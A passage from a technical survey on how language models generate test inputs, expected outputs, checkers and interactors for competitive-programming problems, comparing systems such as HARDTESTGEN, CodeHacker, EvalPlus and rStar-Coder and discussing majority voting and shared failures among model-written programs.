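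This guarantees a range of sizes without relying on the model to choose them, but it leaves special cases largely to chance. For *Maximum Subarray Sum*, the longest list would kill S. Z fails only if every number is negative, which is common in very short lists. If each number is equally likely to be positive or negative, a set with one random list of each size has about a 71% chance of killing Z. A mistake that appears only in long lists with an unusual pattern would probably go undetected.

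The validating function catches mistakes in the generating function, such as a list that is one number short. The procedure doesn't test the validating function. GPT-4o writes both functions from the same problem statement, so a rule it overlooks is likely to be missing from both.

Sung and colleagues replace the generator with a grammar, a set of rules for building a text piece by piece. An ordinary grammar can describe a list of numbers, but it has no way to make the length of the list match the number on the first line. The researchers therefore added counters. For *Maximum Subarray Sum*, such a grammar could be:

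- The input is n, a new line, and then Lₙ.
- Lᵢ is Lᵢ₋₁, a space, and a number x.
- L₁ is a single number x.
- n is between 1 and 200,000, and x is between −10⁹ and 10⁹.

The counter starts at n and drops by one with each number, so the list always has exactly n numbers, which mutation can't guarantee.

The researchers used 1,200 of their hand-written grammars to train CodeT5, a small language model, to translate problem statements into grammars. On 271 other problems, they compared tests generated from its grammars with ten tests per problem that ChatGPT wrote directly.

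| | Tests from CodeT5's grammars | Tests written by ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Legal tests, averaged over problems | 82.32% | 91.38% |
| Problems where every test was legal | 81.18% | 78.97% |
| The same, for 159 problems with easy input formats | 83.65% | 88.68% |
| The same, for 101 with normal formats | 76.24% | 65.35% |
| The same, for 11 with hard formats | 90.91% | 63.64% |

ChatGPT wrote more legal tests overall, but its illegal ones were spread over more problems. A grammar tends to be either right, so that all its tests are legal, or wrong throughout. Since one illegal test can spoil a suite, the second row matters more than the first, and the grammars lead by only about two points there. They do better when the format is complicated, although the difference in the last row is only ten problems to seven.

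The counters prevent structural mistakes, but nothing checks whether the grammar itself is right. When one problem statement limited n to at most 10⁵ digits, CodeT5 limited n itself to at most 10⁵. In other cases, it left out rules that the statement only implied. Counters and ranges also offer no direct way to say that a graph has no cycles. The researchers excluded 23 problems from the evaluation because the input rules were too complex for the system.

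### Prompted inputs compared with a library

*X-Coder* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of using a model to produce test inputs for CodeContests problems. In the first, the model was asked to write out 15 varied inputs per problem itself. In the second, it was given the documentation for CYaRon and asked to write a Python program that produces at least five kinds of input, including boundary cases and large random ones. Solutions already known to be correct passed 77.4% of the time with the inputs the model wrote directly and 87.9% with those produced by its programs.

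A correct solution should always pass, so every failure points to a faulty test. But the measure doesn't separate failures caused by illegal inputs from those caused by wrong expected outputs. In the X-Coder system, the expected outputs come from a vote among model-written solutions. If the comparison used the same votes, some of the 10.5-point difference may reflect how often the vote was right.

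The pass rate also doesn't measure whether the tests catch wrong programs, so a suite of trivial inputs could score 100%. Wu and colleagues found that the solutions agreed with each other less often on the generated inputs (78.8%, compared with 82.0%), which they take as a sign that these inputs are harder and reveal more bugs. Illegal inputs can also cause disagreement, but the higher pass rate makes that explanation less likely here.

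The two methods differ in more than the library. The second prompt calls for a program and particular kinds of input, and it produced more tests per problem, 18.3 on average compared with 13.6. Wu and colleagues limit the comparison to their own system and do not present it as a general benchmark. Neither prompt calls for a validator, so a validator might have prevented some of the remaining 12.1% of failures with generated inputs.

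## How are inputs found that make wrong programs fail?

A legal input is useful only if some wrong program fails on it. Random lists have a fair chance of exposing Z, the program that fails on all-negative lists, only if they are very short. Twenty random lists of five numbers expose it about 47% of the time, but even a million random lists of 50 numbers would almost certainly not.

Trying every small list works better. There are only 39 lists of one to three numbers chosen from −1, 0 and 1, and three of them make Z fail: [−1], [−1, −1] and [−1, −1, −1]. This method finds the mistake without anyone having to guess it. But none of the 39 lists would slow down S, the program that tries every run, so a good suite has to mix several kinds of input.

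### Typed, random and "hacking" inputs

*HARDTESTGEN* (He, Choi and colleagues, 2025), the current version of the *HARDTESTS* paper, combines three kinds of input. It gives GPT-4o the problem statement and a correct solution, but none of the wrong programs that the tests will later be run on.

- **Typed inputs.** The model writes ten small inputs directly, each at most 300 characters long.
- **Random inputs.** The model writes a generator that follows the size limits and other rules in the problem statement, and the system runs it 20 times. If the answer falls into a few categories, such as "possible" and "impossible", the model writes a separate generator for each. One problem asks whether repeated multiplication by 2 or 3 can turn one number into another. For almost any random pair the answer is no, so a single random generator would hardly ever test the other case.
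- **Hacking inputs.** The model describes several solutions that a careless programmer might write, works out when each would fail or run too slowly, and writes a generator for each of those situations. The system runs each one ten times.

Large random inputs can fail to expose a slow program. One AtCoder problem involves a row of up to 100,000 squares of varying heights. You start on any square and keep moving right as long as the next square is no higher, and the program must find the largest possible number of moves. A program from Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, an open model, simulates the walk from every square. If the heights are random, the walks average less than one move, so the program finishes quickly even on a full-size row. One of the hacking generators makes every square lower than the one before, so each walk continues to the end of the row. The program then has to simulate about five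 billion moves and times out.

To measure what each kind of input contributes, He and colleagues tested programs from the smaller Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on only some of the inputs. The table shows precision, the share of passing programs that are correct. Difficulty runs from 1 to 7, and "4+" means level 4 and above.

| Inputs in the suite | AtCoder, difficulty 4+ | AtCoder, difficulty 2 | Codeforces, difficulty 2 |
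|---|---|---|---|
| Typed only | 9.79% | 74.70% | 34.90% |
| Typed and random | 56.00% | 97.64% | 40.70% |
| Typed, random and hacking | 58.33% | 97.58% | 93.30% |

On the hard AtCoder problems, nearly all the improvement came from the random inputs. The percentages are consistent with counts as small as 14 correct programs among 143 that passed at first, 25 that passed after random inputs were added, and 24 that passed after hacking inputs were added. With those counts, the hacking inputs caught only one more wrong program. On the easier Codeforces problems, the hacking inputs accounted for most of the improvement. The result also depends on who wrote the programs. For GPT-4o's programs on the same Codeforces problems, the hacking inputs raised precision only from 95.46% to 95.66%. Across the three language models, 30.0% of the wrong programs were too slow, compared with 14.9% of wrong human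 submissions, so large inputs matter more for testing programs written by models than those written by people.

Running every line of a program, which ordinary software testing often aims to do, isn't enough to find such faults. An example from He and colleagues is Euclid's algorithm for the greatest common divisor, which is only a few lines long. Almost any small pair of numbers runs all of them, but making the algorithm take as many steps as possible requires consecutive Fibonacci numbers (1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on, where each is the sum of the previous two). The model's hacking generator chose such numbers.

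*AutoCode* also has the model generate inputs in three ways, but divides them differently. The first generates every small input where this is practical, as with the 39 lists above. The second generates large random inputs and extreme ones, such as numbers big enough to overflow an integer variable or cases that defeat a common shortcut. The third builds inputs whose structure makes particular algorithms as slow as possible. The system then removes illegal and duplicate inputs, and chooses a set that varies in size, structure and difficulty.

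No single strategy was essential. The full system falsely accepted 1.3% of wrong programs on the 720 recent Codeforces problems. The rate was 1.7% without the exhaustive small inputs, 1.6% without the random and extreme ones, and 1.4% without the slow-running ones, all with a margin of 0.2 points. The last difference could easily be due to chance. The strategies probably overlap, since a large random list is enough to make S time out. The ablation removed only one strategy at a time, so it doesn't show how well any of them would do alone.

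### Attacking a particular program

All these inputs are written without reference to a particular wrong program. Another approach is to show the model one wrong program and ask for an input that makes it fail. Codeforces contestants write such inputs for each other's submissions and call it hacking. Targeting one program should in principle be easier, because anyone who reads Z and notices that the best sum starts at 0 knows exactly what to try.

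*Can LLMs Generate High-Quality Test Cases for Algorithm Problems?* (Yang, Kuang and colleagues, 2025) uses two tasks to test how well language models find inputs that make wrong programs fail. Its benchmark, TestCase-Eval, has 500 Codeforces problems from 2024, each with 200 wrong human submissions. In the blind task, the model is given only the problem statement and writes up to 20 inputs. Its score is the share of wrong submissions that fail on at least one of them. In the targeted task, the model is given one wrong submission and gets one input to make it fail.

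Of the 19 models, Qwen3-32B did best on both tasks.

| | Qwen3-32B | Human experts |
|---|---|---|
| Blind, one input | 50.8% | 56.2% |
| Blind, 20 inputs | 95.7% | 97.2% |
| Targeted, one input | 43.8% | 93.3% |

Seeing the code helped the people a lot, but there is no sign that it helped the model. The two tasks use different selections of wrong programs, so the model's drop from 50.8% to 43.8% doesn't mean that seeing the code hurt its performance. The human scores come from only two experienced contestants working on 20 problems, but the gap on the targeted task is too large for the small sample to matter much.

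Qwen3-32B exposed 52.2% of the programs that gave wrong answers, but only 21.2% of those that ran too slowly. Part of the difference may arise because the task asks for an input rather than a program that generates one, and models can't write out very large inputs.

Cao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Generate Reliable Test Case Generators?*, removed that obstacle. In their benchmark, TCGBench, the model writes a Python generator. (Another benchmark has the same name.) They chose 208 problems that OpenAI's o1-mini had solved on its first attempt, so that the problems themselves would not be too hard to understand. The benchmark has two tasks:

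1. In the validity task, the model writes a generator for the problem. The researchers run it ten times, and at least five correct programs must finish and agree on every input. The main sizes have to be at their maximum, because otherwise a model could pass by generating trivial inputs.
2. In the targeted task, the model also sees a wrong program, one that passes at least 60% of the official tests but not all of them. The generator runs once, and its input must kill that program while a correct one succeeds.

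Most models wrote a valid generator more than 70% of the time, but most succeeded less than 60% of the time on the targeted task. Six experienced student contestants did considerably better on the latter. More attempts helped the models a lot. The researchers took ten samples per task and estimated the chance that at least one of k attempts works as

1 − C(10 − c, k) / C(10, k),

where c is the number of successful samples and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. If four of the ten samples succeed, the estimate is 40% for one attempt and about 98% for five. This assumes that somebody can recognise the successful attempt, which is easy here because the researchers know that the program is wrong and have a correct one to compare it with.

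Cao and colleagues also investigated why models fail. For 66 of the wrong programs, they wrote down the mistake and the kind of input that would reveal it. One program searches a text for many patterns at once, but has a wrong link at the root of its search structure. For this program, they advised using short patterns that begin or end longer ones, such as "a", "ab" and "cab", in a text where they overlap repeatedly. With such notes in the prompt, all three models tested did much better on their first attempt, so diagnosing the mistake is a large part of the difficulty. But even with the notes, some programs didn't fail in any of the ten attempts, so diagnosis isn't the only difficulty.

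### CodeHacker: running the program before attacking it

Reading code is an unreliable way to find its mistakes, so Shi and colleagues let the model run the target too. In CodeHacker, a model called the Code Analyst reads the program, tries small inputs on it, and uses Python to check calculations, for example whether an intermediate value would exceed the range of a 64-bit integer. It then plans an attack, and the system generates the input in one of three ways:

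- A stress test uses very large inputs or extreme structures.
- A model writes an input aimed at the mistake that the analyst found.
- A special generator attacks hashing. Some programs compare long strings by their hashes, which are short numbers computed from the strings, and treat two strings as equal if the numbers match. The generator looks for different strings with the same hash. If there are M possible hashes, about √M random strings are usually enough, or roughly 40,000 for a billion possible hashes.

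*Solvita* divides the work in almost the same way. An analyst inspects the candidate program, runs experiments if necessary, and passes its report to one of three generators.

In CodeHacker, a language model looks for inputs that make a target program fail, but it never writes the expected output. An attack counts only if the validator accepts the input, a reference solution handles it correctly and the target fails. The targets had passed the CodeContests+ tests but been rejected by the official judge, so programs with obvious mistakes had already been filtered out. DeepSeek V3.2 found successful attacks on 64.83% of the targets and GPT-5-Mini on 51.40%. Without its step-by-step reasoning mode, DeepSeek's rate fell to 23.76%.

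Shi and colleagues then tested the system with parts removed, using GPT-5-Mini. Without the analyst, the success rate fell only slightly, from 51.40% to 49.86%. Without the loop that lets the model correct a failed attempt, it fell to 46.60%. The researchers attribute this drop to the difficulty of writing a strictly legal attack in one attempt. The hashing generator succeeded every time, but only about 0.4% of submissions used the kind of hashing it attacks.

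An input written to make one wrong program fail can also make others fail. Shi and colleagues added the inputs that succeeded against their targets to the tests for 1,000 problems with several right answers. The share of wrong programs that the tests rejected rose from 84.04% to 96.05%, while the share of correct programs that passed fell only from 96.62% to 96.38%. However, the targets were wrong programs from the same dataset, so part of the gain probably comes from those targets failing. The figures don't show how much comes from programs the system had never seen.

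### What a model learns from running its tests

*CodeContests-O* applies feedback to the whole suite. The model writes tests for a problem, and the system runs them on solutions known to be correct or wrong. If a correct solution fails or a wrong one passes, the system returns the result to the model, which revises the tests. For *Maximum Subarray Sum*, the result might show that Z passes every test, and the model might add a command for all-negative lists.

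The resulting tests accept 89.35% of correct solutions and reject 90.30% of wrong ones, measured on a pool of about 11 million solutions. The method needs solutions labelled as correct and as wrong, so it can't be used on a problem that nobody has attempted. It also needs the labels to be accurate, and Xie, Xie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors* that the official judge sometimes accepts a program with a hidden mistake. If a generated test catches that mistake, the loop wrongly treats the test as faulty and changes it.

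It is also hard to tell how much of the improvement in such a loop comes from the feedback. Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026, *Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation*) examined this using two small Qwen models (7 and 9 billion parameters) and simpler procedures than those of *CodeContests-O*. They started with up to three inputs from one call to the model, then added six more by mutating existing inputs. They selected up to three tests that made the largest number of wrong programs fail in one group, and counted how many failed in a separate group. One accepted program supplied the expected outputs.

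Mutation and selection seemed to raise the kill rate by 10.58 to 13.38 percentage points, depending on the model and the set of problems. The researchers then ran the selected inputs on the other accepted programs and deleted every test on which any of them failed or disagreed. This shrank the gain to between −1.47 and 2.18 points. Two reviewers examined a sample of the deleted inputs, and both judged an estimated 94.41% to be invalid and 3.60% valid. Mutation and selection had mostly been finding invalid inputs on which programs happen to behave differently.

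A fair comparison must also give every method the same number of candidate inputs. After the audit, the kill rate was 6.01 to 18.83 points higher when Liang and colleagues asked the model for two more independent sets of inputs than when they mutated the old ones. Much of the apparent learning in such a loop can therefore come from having more candidates to choose from, or from incorrect tests.

In a further experiment, the model revised its inputs over three rounds. After each round, the researchers showed it which wrong programs, identified only by labels, its earlier inputs had caused to fail and which still passed. For comparison, they gave it placebo feedback that had the same format and similar totals but shuffled which inputs had caused which programs to fail.

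On 114 problems, the three-round loop lowered the smaller model's kill rate by 6.11 points compared with independent calls and raised the larger model's by 2.73. The placebo changed the rates by similar amounts, −6.24 and +3.23 points. On another 138 problems, real feedback beat the placebo by 1.99 points for the smaller model and 0.28 for the larger one. The researchers had set two points as the smallest difference that would matter, and the margins of error were too wide for a firm conclusion. The smaller model's gain from real feedback also disappeared when they compared equal numbers of usable inputs.

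These results show that a loop can improve a test suite without the model learning anything from which wrong programs the tests caught. They don't refute *CodeContests-O*, because the models in the audit never saw the wrong programs or their outputs and so had little to reason from. Stronger models might also use the same feedback better.

Other kinds of feedback may be more useful. Xie and colleagues studied coding agents, which can write code, run it and revise it. Their agents see a problem statement and one correct solution, but not the programs to be tested. On 19 problems with 62 wrong programs, an agent's 50 inputs made 90.3% of the programs fail. Inputs from a single call to the same model, which could not run anything, made 66.5% fail. Mixing inputs from four separate calls, still 50 in total, raised this to 79.0%, so about half of the agent's advantage may come from variety. A single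 call also gets no signal about whether its inputs are legal, and CodeHacker's correction loop seems to help because it provides one.

### Why the first input is a poor guide

Xie and colleagues also looked at how much each additional input contributes, using the wrong human submissions from TestCase-Eval. They compared an agent's inputs with the same number of cheap random ones. On a normalised measure of how many wrong programs the inputs catch, the first random input scored 0.65 and the first agent input only 0.32. But the random inputs soon kept catching the same programs. Late in the sequence, each new random input added 0.004 on average, while each new agent input added 0.026, about six times as much. (They drew the inputs in random order, so "first" means any one input.)

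Agents without execution feedback did almost as well at this stage, adding 0.025 per input. The later inputs therefore probably remain useful because the ideas behind them vary. An agent may include one input for negative numbers, one for ties and one for overflow, and each catches only a few programs, but different ones. Xie and colleagues describe this evidence as an association, since they did not vary the diversity of the inputs directly.

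Random inputs may do well at first because many wrong submissions are easy to catch. In the audit by Liang and colleagues, the public examples alone exposed 41.61% of 2,836 wrong programs. Xie and colleagues used newer Codeforces problems and only wrong programs that had already passed the public examples. In that setting, a single random input no longer beat a single input from an agent.

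## How are expected outputs obtained when a correct solution exists?

The test writer can run a reference solution on the input and use the result as the expected output. For *Maximum Subarray Sum*, the one-pass program can compute the answer for a list of 200,000 numbers almost instantly. He and colleagues collected contest problems from 13 platforms, and 68% of them came with at least one solution labelled as correct.

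### EvalPlus and the mistakes in HumanEval

*Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) introduced EvalPlus, an influential early example built to find wrong programs that pass HumanEval's few tests. One HumanEval problem asks for the elements that two lists have in common, sorted and without duplicates. ChatGPT wrote a function that sorts the common elements and then converts them to a set, which loses the order. The function passed all of HumanEval's tests but failed when both lists were 6, 8, 1.

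EvalPlus adds tests in four steps:

1. ChatGPT sees the reference solution and some existing test inputs, and writes about 30 new inputs per problem that aim at difficult cases.
2. A program mutates these inputs according to their type. It raises or lowers an integer by one, removes or repeats an item in a list, or cuts out part of a string. The results go back into the pool for further mutation, until there are about 1,000 more inputs.
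3. A contract, which is a line or two of code stating what the function may assume (such as n > 0), filters out illegal inputs. The researchers wrote contracts by hand for 83 of the 164 problems.
4. EvalPlus runs the reference solution and the candidate on every input and compares their outputs.

AlphaCode's mutations could leave a list whose length didn't match the number on the first line. EvalPlus changes Python values, so a mutated list is still a list. If ChatGPT suggested the list −1, 3 for the running example, removing the 3 would leave a list on which Z would fail, because Z fails when every number is negative. Removing the −1 as well would leave an empty list, which the problem forbids, so the contract is still necessary.

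The average number of tests per problem rose from fewer than ten to 764. The table shows the share of problems that four of the 26 models solved when each wrote one program per problem.

| Model | Original tests | With the added tests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 88.4% | 76.2% |
| ChatGPT | 73.2% | 63.4% |
| WizardCoder-CodeLlama | 73.2% | 64.6% |
| Phind-CodeLlama | 71.3% | 67.1% |

GPT-4's drop amounts to 20 problems. The ranking also changed, with the two open models at the bottom of the table moving ahead of ChatGPT after scoring no better than it before. They lead by only two and six problems, which is weak evidence that they were better, but the change shows that a ranking can depend on which wrong programs the tests miss.

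Liu and colleagues also rewrote every reference solution in HumanEval, compared the new versions with the originals, and found that 18 of the originals, or 11%, were faulty. Ten had faulty logic, five failed on edge cases such as an empty list, and three were too slow. One faulty solution was meant to check whether a date is valid. It should have rejected the 31st only in months with 30 days, but a missing pair of brackets made it reject the 31st of every month, including valid dates such as 12-31-1999. None of the original tests revealed this. If EvalPlus had used that program to label its inputs, it would have failed every model that handled the date correctly.

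Running 764 tests per problem is slow, so the researchers also looked for a smaller set that would work nearly as well. Choosing tests that together run every branch of the reference solution left 11.3 per problem, but GPT-4's score rose back to 86.0%, so many wrong programs were passing again. Choosing tests that together catch every wrong program from the other models worked much better, leaving 13.8 per problem and giving GPT-4 a score of 78.7%, close to its result on the full suite.

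These scores are now mainly of historical interest. GPT-4 solved three quarters of the stricter benchmark in 2023, so it can do little to distinguish today's much stronger models. The method still serves as a baseline. In August 2026, Xie and colleagues tried a version of it on new Codeforces problems. Contest inputs are plain text without Python types, so their version could only treat each piece of text as an integer or a string, without information about the input's full structure.

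### How many references are enough?

Comparing two versions of each solution exposed the mistakes in HumanEval, and later systems routinely compare solutions too. He et al. collect up to eight human solutions per problem, starting with those from the most reliable sources, and run them all on every input. If two solutions give equivalent outputs on more than 90% of the inputs, the system accepts the pair and uses the outputs they agree on.

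This only partly protects against a single bad reference. Suppose a contest judge accepted Z as correct because none of its tests used an all-negative list. If 5 of 100 inputs are all negative, Z and the one-pass program agree on the other 95 and pass the 90% rule. Those 95 outputs are right, but the system discards the five inputs that could have exposed Z. If both programs in the pair make Z's mistake, they agree on all 100 inputs, and the suite rejects every correct program.

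Wrong reference solutions are common enough to matter. He et al. tried to produce tests for about 32,500 problems and succeeded for 81.9%. For 6.62% of the problems, every supposedly correct program was wrong, and for another 5.85%, the agreement rule left no outputs.

*Klear-CodeTest* (Fu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses agreement between solutions to check the inputs as well. Its dataset contains only problems with at least two solutions that pass the available tests. A language model writes one generator that produces 80 ordinary candidate inputs and another that produces 20 edge cases. Two solutions run on each candidate under the problem's time and memory limits, and the system keeps the input only if their outputs are identical. If the outputs differ or a solution runs out of time, the system returns the error to the model, which revises the generator up to three times. The finished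 dataset has 27,965 problems with an average of 86 tests each.

Fu and colleagues use this check instead of the model-written validator in CodeContests+. It can catch inputs that break a rule a validator would have overlooked, but only if the two solutions behave differently on them, and often they don't. In the earlier example, where 5% of correct programs treat an illegal input differently from the rest, two programs picked at random would agree about 90% of the time.

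In August 2026, Xie and colleagues measured what extra reference solutions contribute. Their audit of AtCoder's official tests took expected outputs from eight accepted human solutions per problem and certified 589 accepted submissions as wrong. When they repeated the judging with fewer references, a single reference still caught 92.5% of these submissions, and three caught all of them.

In their audit of feedback loops, Liang and colleagues varied how many accepted programs had to agree on a test before it counted. Invalid inputs accounted for most of the considerable gain in kill rate that mutating a model's inputs had seemed to produce. The table shows how this gain shrank as they required more programs to agree. The ranges cover two models and two sets of problems.

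| Accepted programs that must agree | Apparent gain from mutation |
|---|---|
| One | 10.58 to 13.38 points |
| Two | 3.60 to 4.32 points |
| Three | 1.11 to 2.38 points |
| All available (three to ten) | −1.47 to 2.18 points |

Adding a second reference program makes the largest difference. It also changes which method looks better. With one reference, the larger model's mutated inputs seemed slightly better than inputs from additional independent calls, but with two they were 4 to 6 points worse.

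Three references were enough for Xie and colleagues, but in Liang and colleagues' audit, adding a fourth or later reference, where available, still removed some false gain. A likely reason is that Xie and colleagues used a separate validator to remove illegal inputs, so their references only had to supply the output. Liang and colleagues had no validator and could detect an illegal input only when the references disagreed. The 92.5% figure also counts only real faults that a smaller panel would have missed, and doesn't measure how often that panel would have marked a correct program as wrong.

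Even eight reference solutions can share the same mistake. Before settling on 589 faults, Xie and colleagues had 729 repeatable failures. They checked each one against a larger sample of 80 accepted submissions and withdrew 125 because most of the sample agreed with the program that had failed. Of these, 123 came from a single problem, so one mistake shared by the references caused nearly all the false alarms. Such an error barely changes an average over many problems, but it makes the test suite unreliable for the problem where it occurs.

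### What agreement does and does not prove

Liang and colleagues distinguish three kinds of evidence that an expected output is valid, and each supports a different conclusion.

One measure of the expected outputs a model writes is how often they match the outputs of accepted programs, on inputs where all the accepted programs agree. On 114 problems from TestCase-Eval, a smaller model's outputs matched 27.79% of the time and a larger model's 50.12%. A match is strong evidence, but not proof, that the output follows from the problem statement.

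The second is the output of a single accepted program. This avoids the model's calculation mistakes, but it doesn't show that the input is valid, because a program may print something even for an invalid input. Suppose a test for *Maximum Subarray Sum* contains an empty list. One correct program starts its best sum at a huge negative number, such as −10¹⁸, and prints that. Another starts with the first element of the list and crashes. If the first program provides the expected output, the test fails almost every other program, right or wrong. A system that favors tests that many programs fail would rank this one highly.

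The third is agreement among several accepted programs. It would probably expose the empty list, since correct programs need not handle it the same way. But agreement doesn't prove that an input is legal either. A list of 300,000 numbers exceeds the limit of 200,000, yet programs that read one number at a time will all print the same sum. A correct program that reserved memory for only 200,000 numbers may crash, and the test will wrongly reject it. Programs can also agree because their authors misread the problem in the same way.

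A test can be good even when accepted programs disagree on its output. The two reviewers in this audit examined 300 disputed inputs and agreed that 18 were legal. The answers they worked out supported the original reference for 13 of the 18, a different accepted program for one, and neither clearly for the other four. In three cases, the programs agreed once they had looser time and memory limits, so the apparent disagreement had been about speed. Discarding every disputed input therefore loses a few good tests, possibly including demanding ones that slow programs fail.

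### Problems with several right answers

Some problems allow more than one answer, so correct programs can disagree on the same legal input. Wang and colleagues note that the stored output for these problems is usually only one of the possible answers. Both labelling and judging then need a checker, also called a special judge.

Each checker that GPT-4o wrote for He and colleagues is a Python function that receives the test input, the candidate's output and the reference output. How much it needs the reference output depends on the problem:

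- If the answer is a list in any order, the function sorts both lists and compares them.
- One problem asks the program to give every undirected link in a network a direction so that no cycle forms, or to print "NO" if this is impossible. The reference output shows whether a solution exists. If it does, the function checks that the candidate's links are all in the input and form no cycle.
- Another asks for two different numbers between l and r where the second is divisible by the first. The function checks these conditions directly and ignores the reference output. For the range 1 to 10, it accepts both 2, 4 and 3, 9.

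He and colleagues use the same function to decide whether two references agree, so a mistake in it can cause errors at both stages. If it is too strict, two correct references may seem to disagree, and the system loses good tests. If it is too lenient, the system misses real disagreements between the references and later accepts wrong programs.

Checkers also handle smaller differences, such as rounding or "Yes" instead of "YES". Xie and colleagues at first required outputs to match exactly, and later had to withdraw 15 of their accusations because the outputs differed only by an acceptable rounding error.

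Models often get checkers wrong. Fu and colleagues had a model write checkers for 700 problems that needed them, and counted a checker as valid if its pass rate on 100 generated tests was above 95%. Only 334 met this standard. After the model reviewed each checker and repaired it if necessary, the number rose to 426, which left 274 problems (39%) without a valid checker. Most of the repairs made the validity checks stricter or the tolerance for rounding more reasonable.

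In *AutoCode*, the model writes three checkers and 40 cases for choosing between them, much as it does for validators. Each case contains a legal input, the reference output, another plausible output that may be wrong, and the correct verdict. The system keeps the checker that gets the most verdicts right. On 720 recent Codeforces problems, the tests rejected 1.2% of correct submissions with this selection and 1.4% without it. The margin of error was 0.3 points, so the difference could be due to chance. Shi and colleagues instead repair a single checker. The model looks for cases that the checker misjudges, and each one goes into the prompt for the next version.

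Both August 2026 audits avoided these difficulties by leaving out problems with several right answers, so their results on the number of references don't cover roughly a quarter of contest problems. For those problems, adding references helps only if the checker can compare them correctly.

### Interactive problems

Some problems need more than a checker because the input depends on what the program does. In a guessing game, for instance, the program guesses a secret number and, after each guess, receives "too high" or "too low" as input. A program called an interactor supplies these responses and gives the verdict at the end.

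*AutoCode* uses the reference solution to choose an interactor:

1. The model makes small changes to the reference solution, such as replacing "<" with "≤", shifting a value by one or removing a check. The altered copies, called mutants, are supposed to be wrong.
2. The model writes three candidate interactors.
3. Each interactor runs against the reference solution and all the mutants.
4. The system prefers an interactor that accepts the reference solution. Among those that do, it picks the one that rejects the most mutants.

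The order of the criteria matters. If there are ten mutants, an interactor that rejects all ten but also rejects the reference solution is useless, so it ranks below one that accepts the reference solution and rejects only six mutants.

In the guessing game, the reference solution might repeatedly halve the range of possible numbers. A mutant that shifts the boundary by one could miss a secret number at the end of the range. An interactor that always picks a number in the middle might never expose this error, but one that also tries both ends would, so the system would choose the second interactor.

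This way of selecting an interactor has two weaknesses. Some changes to a program don't affect its answers, so a mutant may still be correct, and an interactor then scores higher for wrongly rejecting it. The system also tests each interactor against only one correct solution, so the selected interactor can mishandle queries that solution never makes and reject a correct program that searches differently. Running several independent human solutions against each interactor would help with this second weakness, just as additional references help with ordinary outputs. The 720 Codeforces problems include interactive ones, but the published error rates combine them with the rest, so they don't show how well this method works on its own.

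## Can a majority vote of candidate solutions supply the expected output?

A newly invented problem has no accepted solutions to run for the expected output. *rStar-Coder* contains hundreds of thousands of problems written by a language model, and the training problems in *X-Coder* are all synthetic. For such problems, one option is to have a model write several candidate solutions, run them all on each test input, and take the most common output as the expected one.

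Majority voting does not require knowing in advance which candidates are correct. Like CodeT, it assumes that correct programs produce the same output for a given input, while incorrect ones produce many different outputs.

### What voting can add

Suppose five programs each print the right output 80% of the time, independently of each other. The chance that at least three of them are right is

10(0.8)³(0.2)² + 5(0.8)⁴(0.2) + (0.8)⁵ ≈ 0.942.

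The majority is therefore right 94.2% of the time, or 99.6% with fifteen programs. If the wrong outputs all differ, the vote is right even more often, because two matching correct outputs beat three different wrong ones.

Now suppose that on 10% of problems all the programs share one misreading of the statement. For the average to stay at 80%, each program must be right 88.9% of the time on the other problems. A vote of five is then right 98.8% of the time on those problems and never on the misread ones, or 89.0% overall. Adding more votes cannot raise this above 90%. A single program is right 80% of the time in both cases, so its accuracy can't be used to tell which case applies.

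Voting can also lower accuracy. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that, for questions with two possible answers, the majority of a large enough sample is right if each answer is right more than half the time, and wrong if each is right less than half the time. At 40% accuracy, a vote of five is right 31.7% of the time and a vote of fifteen 21.3%. When there are many possible outputs, 40% can be enough, as long as no single wrong output is more common than the right one.

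For *Maximum Subarray Sum*, suppose three of five candidates are copies of Z, the program that fails on all-negative lists, and the other two are correct. On −1, 3, −2, 5, 3, −5, 2, 2, all five print 9. On −3, −1, −2, the copies of Z print 0 and the correct programs print −1, so the vote wrongly sets the expected output to 0. If only one of the suite's 100 inputs is all negative, 99% of the expected outputs are right, but the suite can't detect Z's bug because the wrong output is for the only input that triggers it.

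### Do programs from language models fail independently?

Software engineers faced this question long before language models, in N-version programming, where separate teams write the same program and the system takes a majority vote of the outputs. In 1986, Knight and Leveson had 27 students each write the same missile-defence program and ran the programs on a million random inputs. Several programs failed on the same input much more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

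In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of the students. They varied the agent, the underlying model and the programming language, and kept the 48 programs that passed 200 screening tests. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of the million inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. They traced many of these failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification.

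Voting still reduced the average number of inputs that caused a failure, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a majority of three. But of the 17,296 possible trios, 11,844 never failed, so the other 5,452 must have failed on about 416 inputs each on average, which is no better than a single program. Voting evidently removed the faults that only one member of a trio had, but not the shared ones.

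*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) studied programs that twelve models wrote in five languages for 224 contest-style problems, which are closer to the ones that matter here. If two programs fail F₁ and F₂ of T tests independently, they should share about F₁F₂/T failures. For instance, two programs that each fail 10 of 100 tests should share about one failure. The programs in the study shared far more failures than independence would predict.

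A majority vote of five raised the share of fully correct results from 0.88 to 0.91, which is 44% of the gain expected if the voters had failed independently. When all the voters came from the same model, that proportion was below 30%. The choice of models mattered much more than the programming language or the prompt.

Even a unanimous vote can be wrong. *Estimating Correctness Without Oracles in LLM-Based Code Generation* (Valentin, Madadi et al., 2025) starts from the fact that if two programs print different outputs for the same input, at least one is wrong. The chance that two sampled programs disagree is therefore at most twice the chance that any one sampled program is wrong. This gives a minimum for the chance of error, but no maximum, even when all the programs agree.

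One study sampled ten programs per task from each of 16 models and ran them on about 1,000 inputs. In roughly a third of the tasks where programs made errors, the programs did not disagree on any input. On tasks without disagreement, an average of 19% of the outputs for MBPP and 5% for HumanEval still differed from those of the benchmark's own solution, compared with 30% and 11% over all tasks. Agreement is therefore useful evidence that an output is correct, but far from proof. Some of the MBPP errors may come from ambiguous problem statements, which can result in every program implementing the same reasonable but unintended interpretation.

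### rStar-Coder: agreement on every input

The procedure in *rStar-Coder*, called mutual verification, compares whole solutions:

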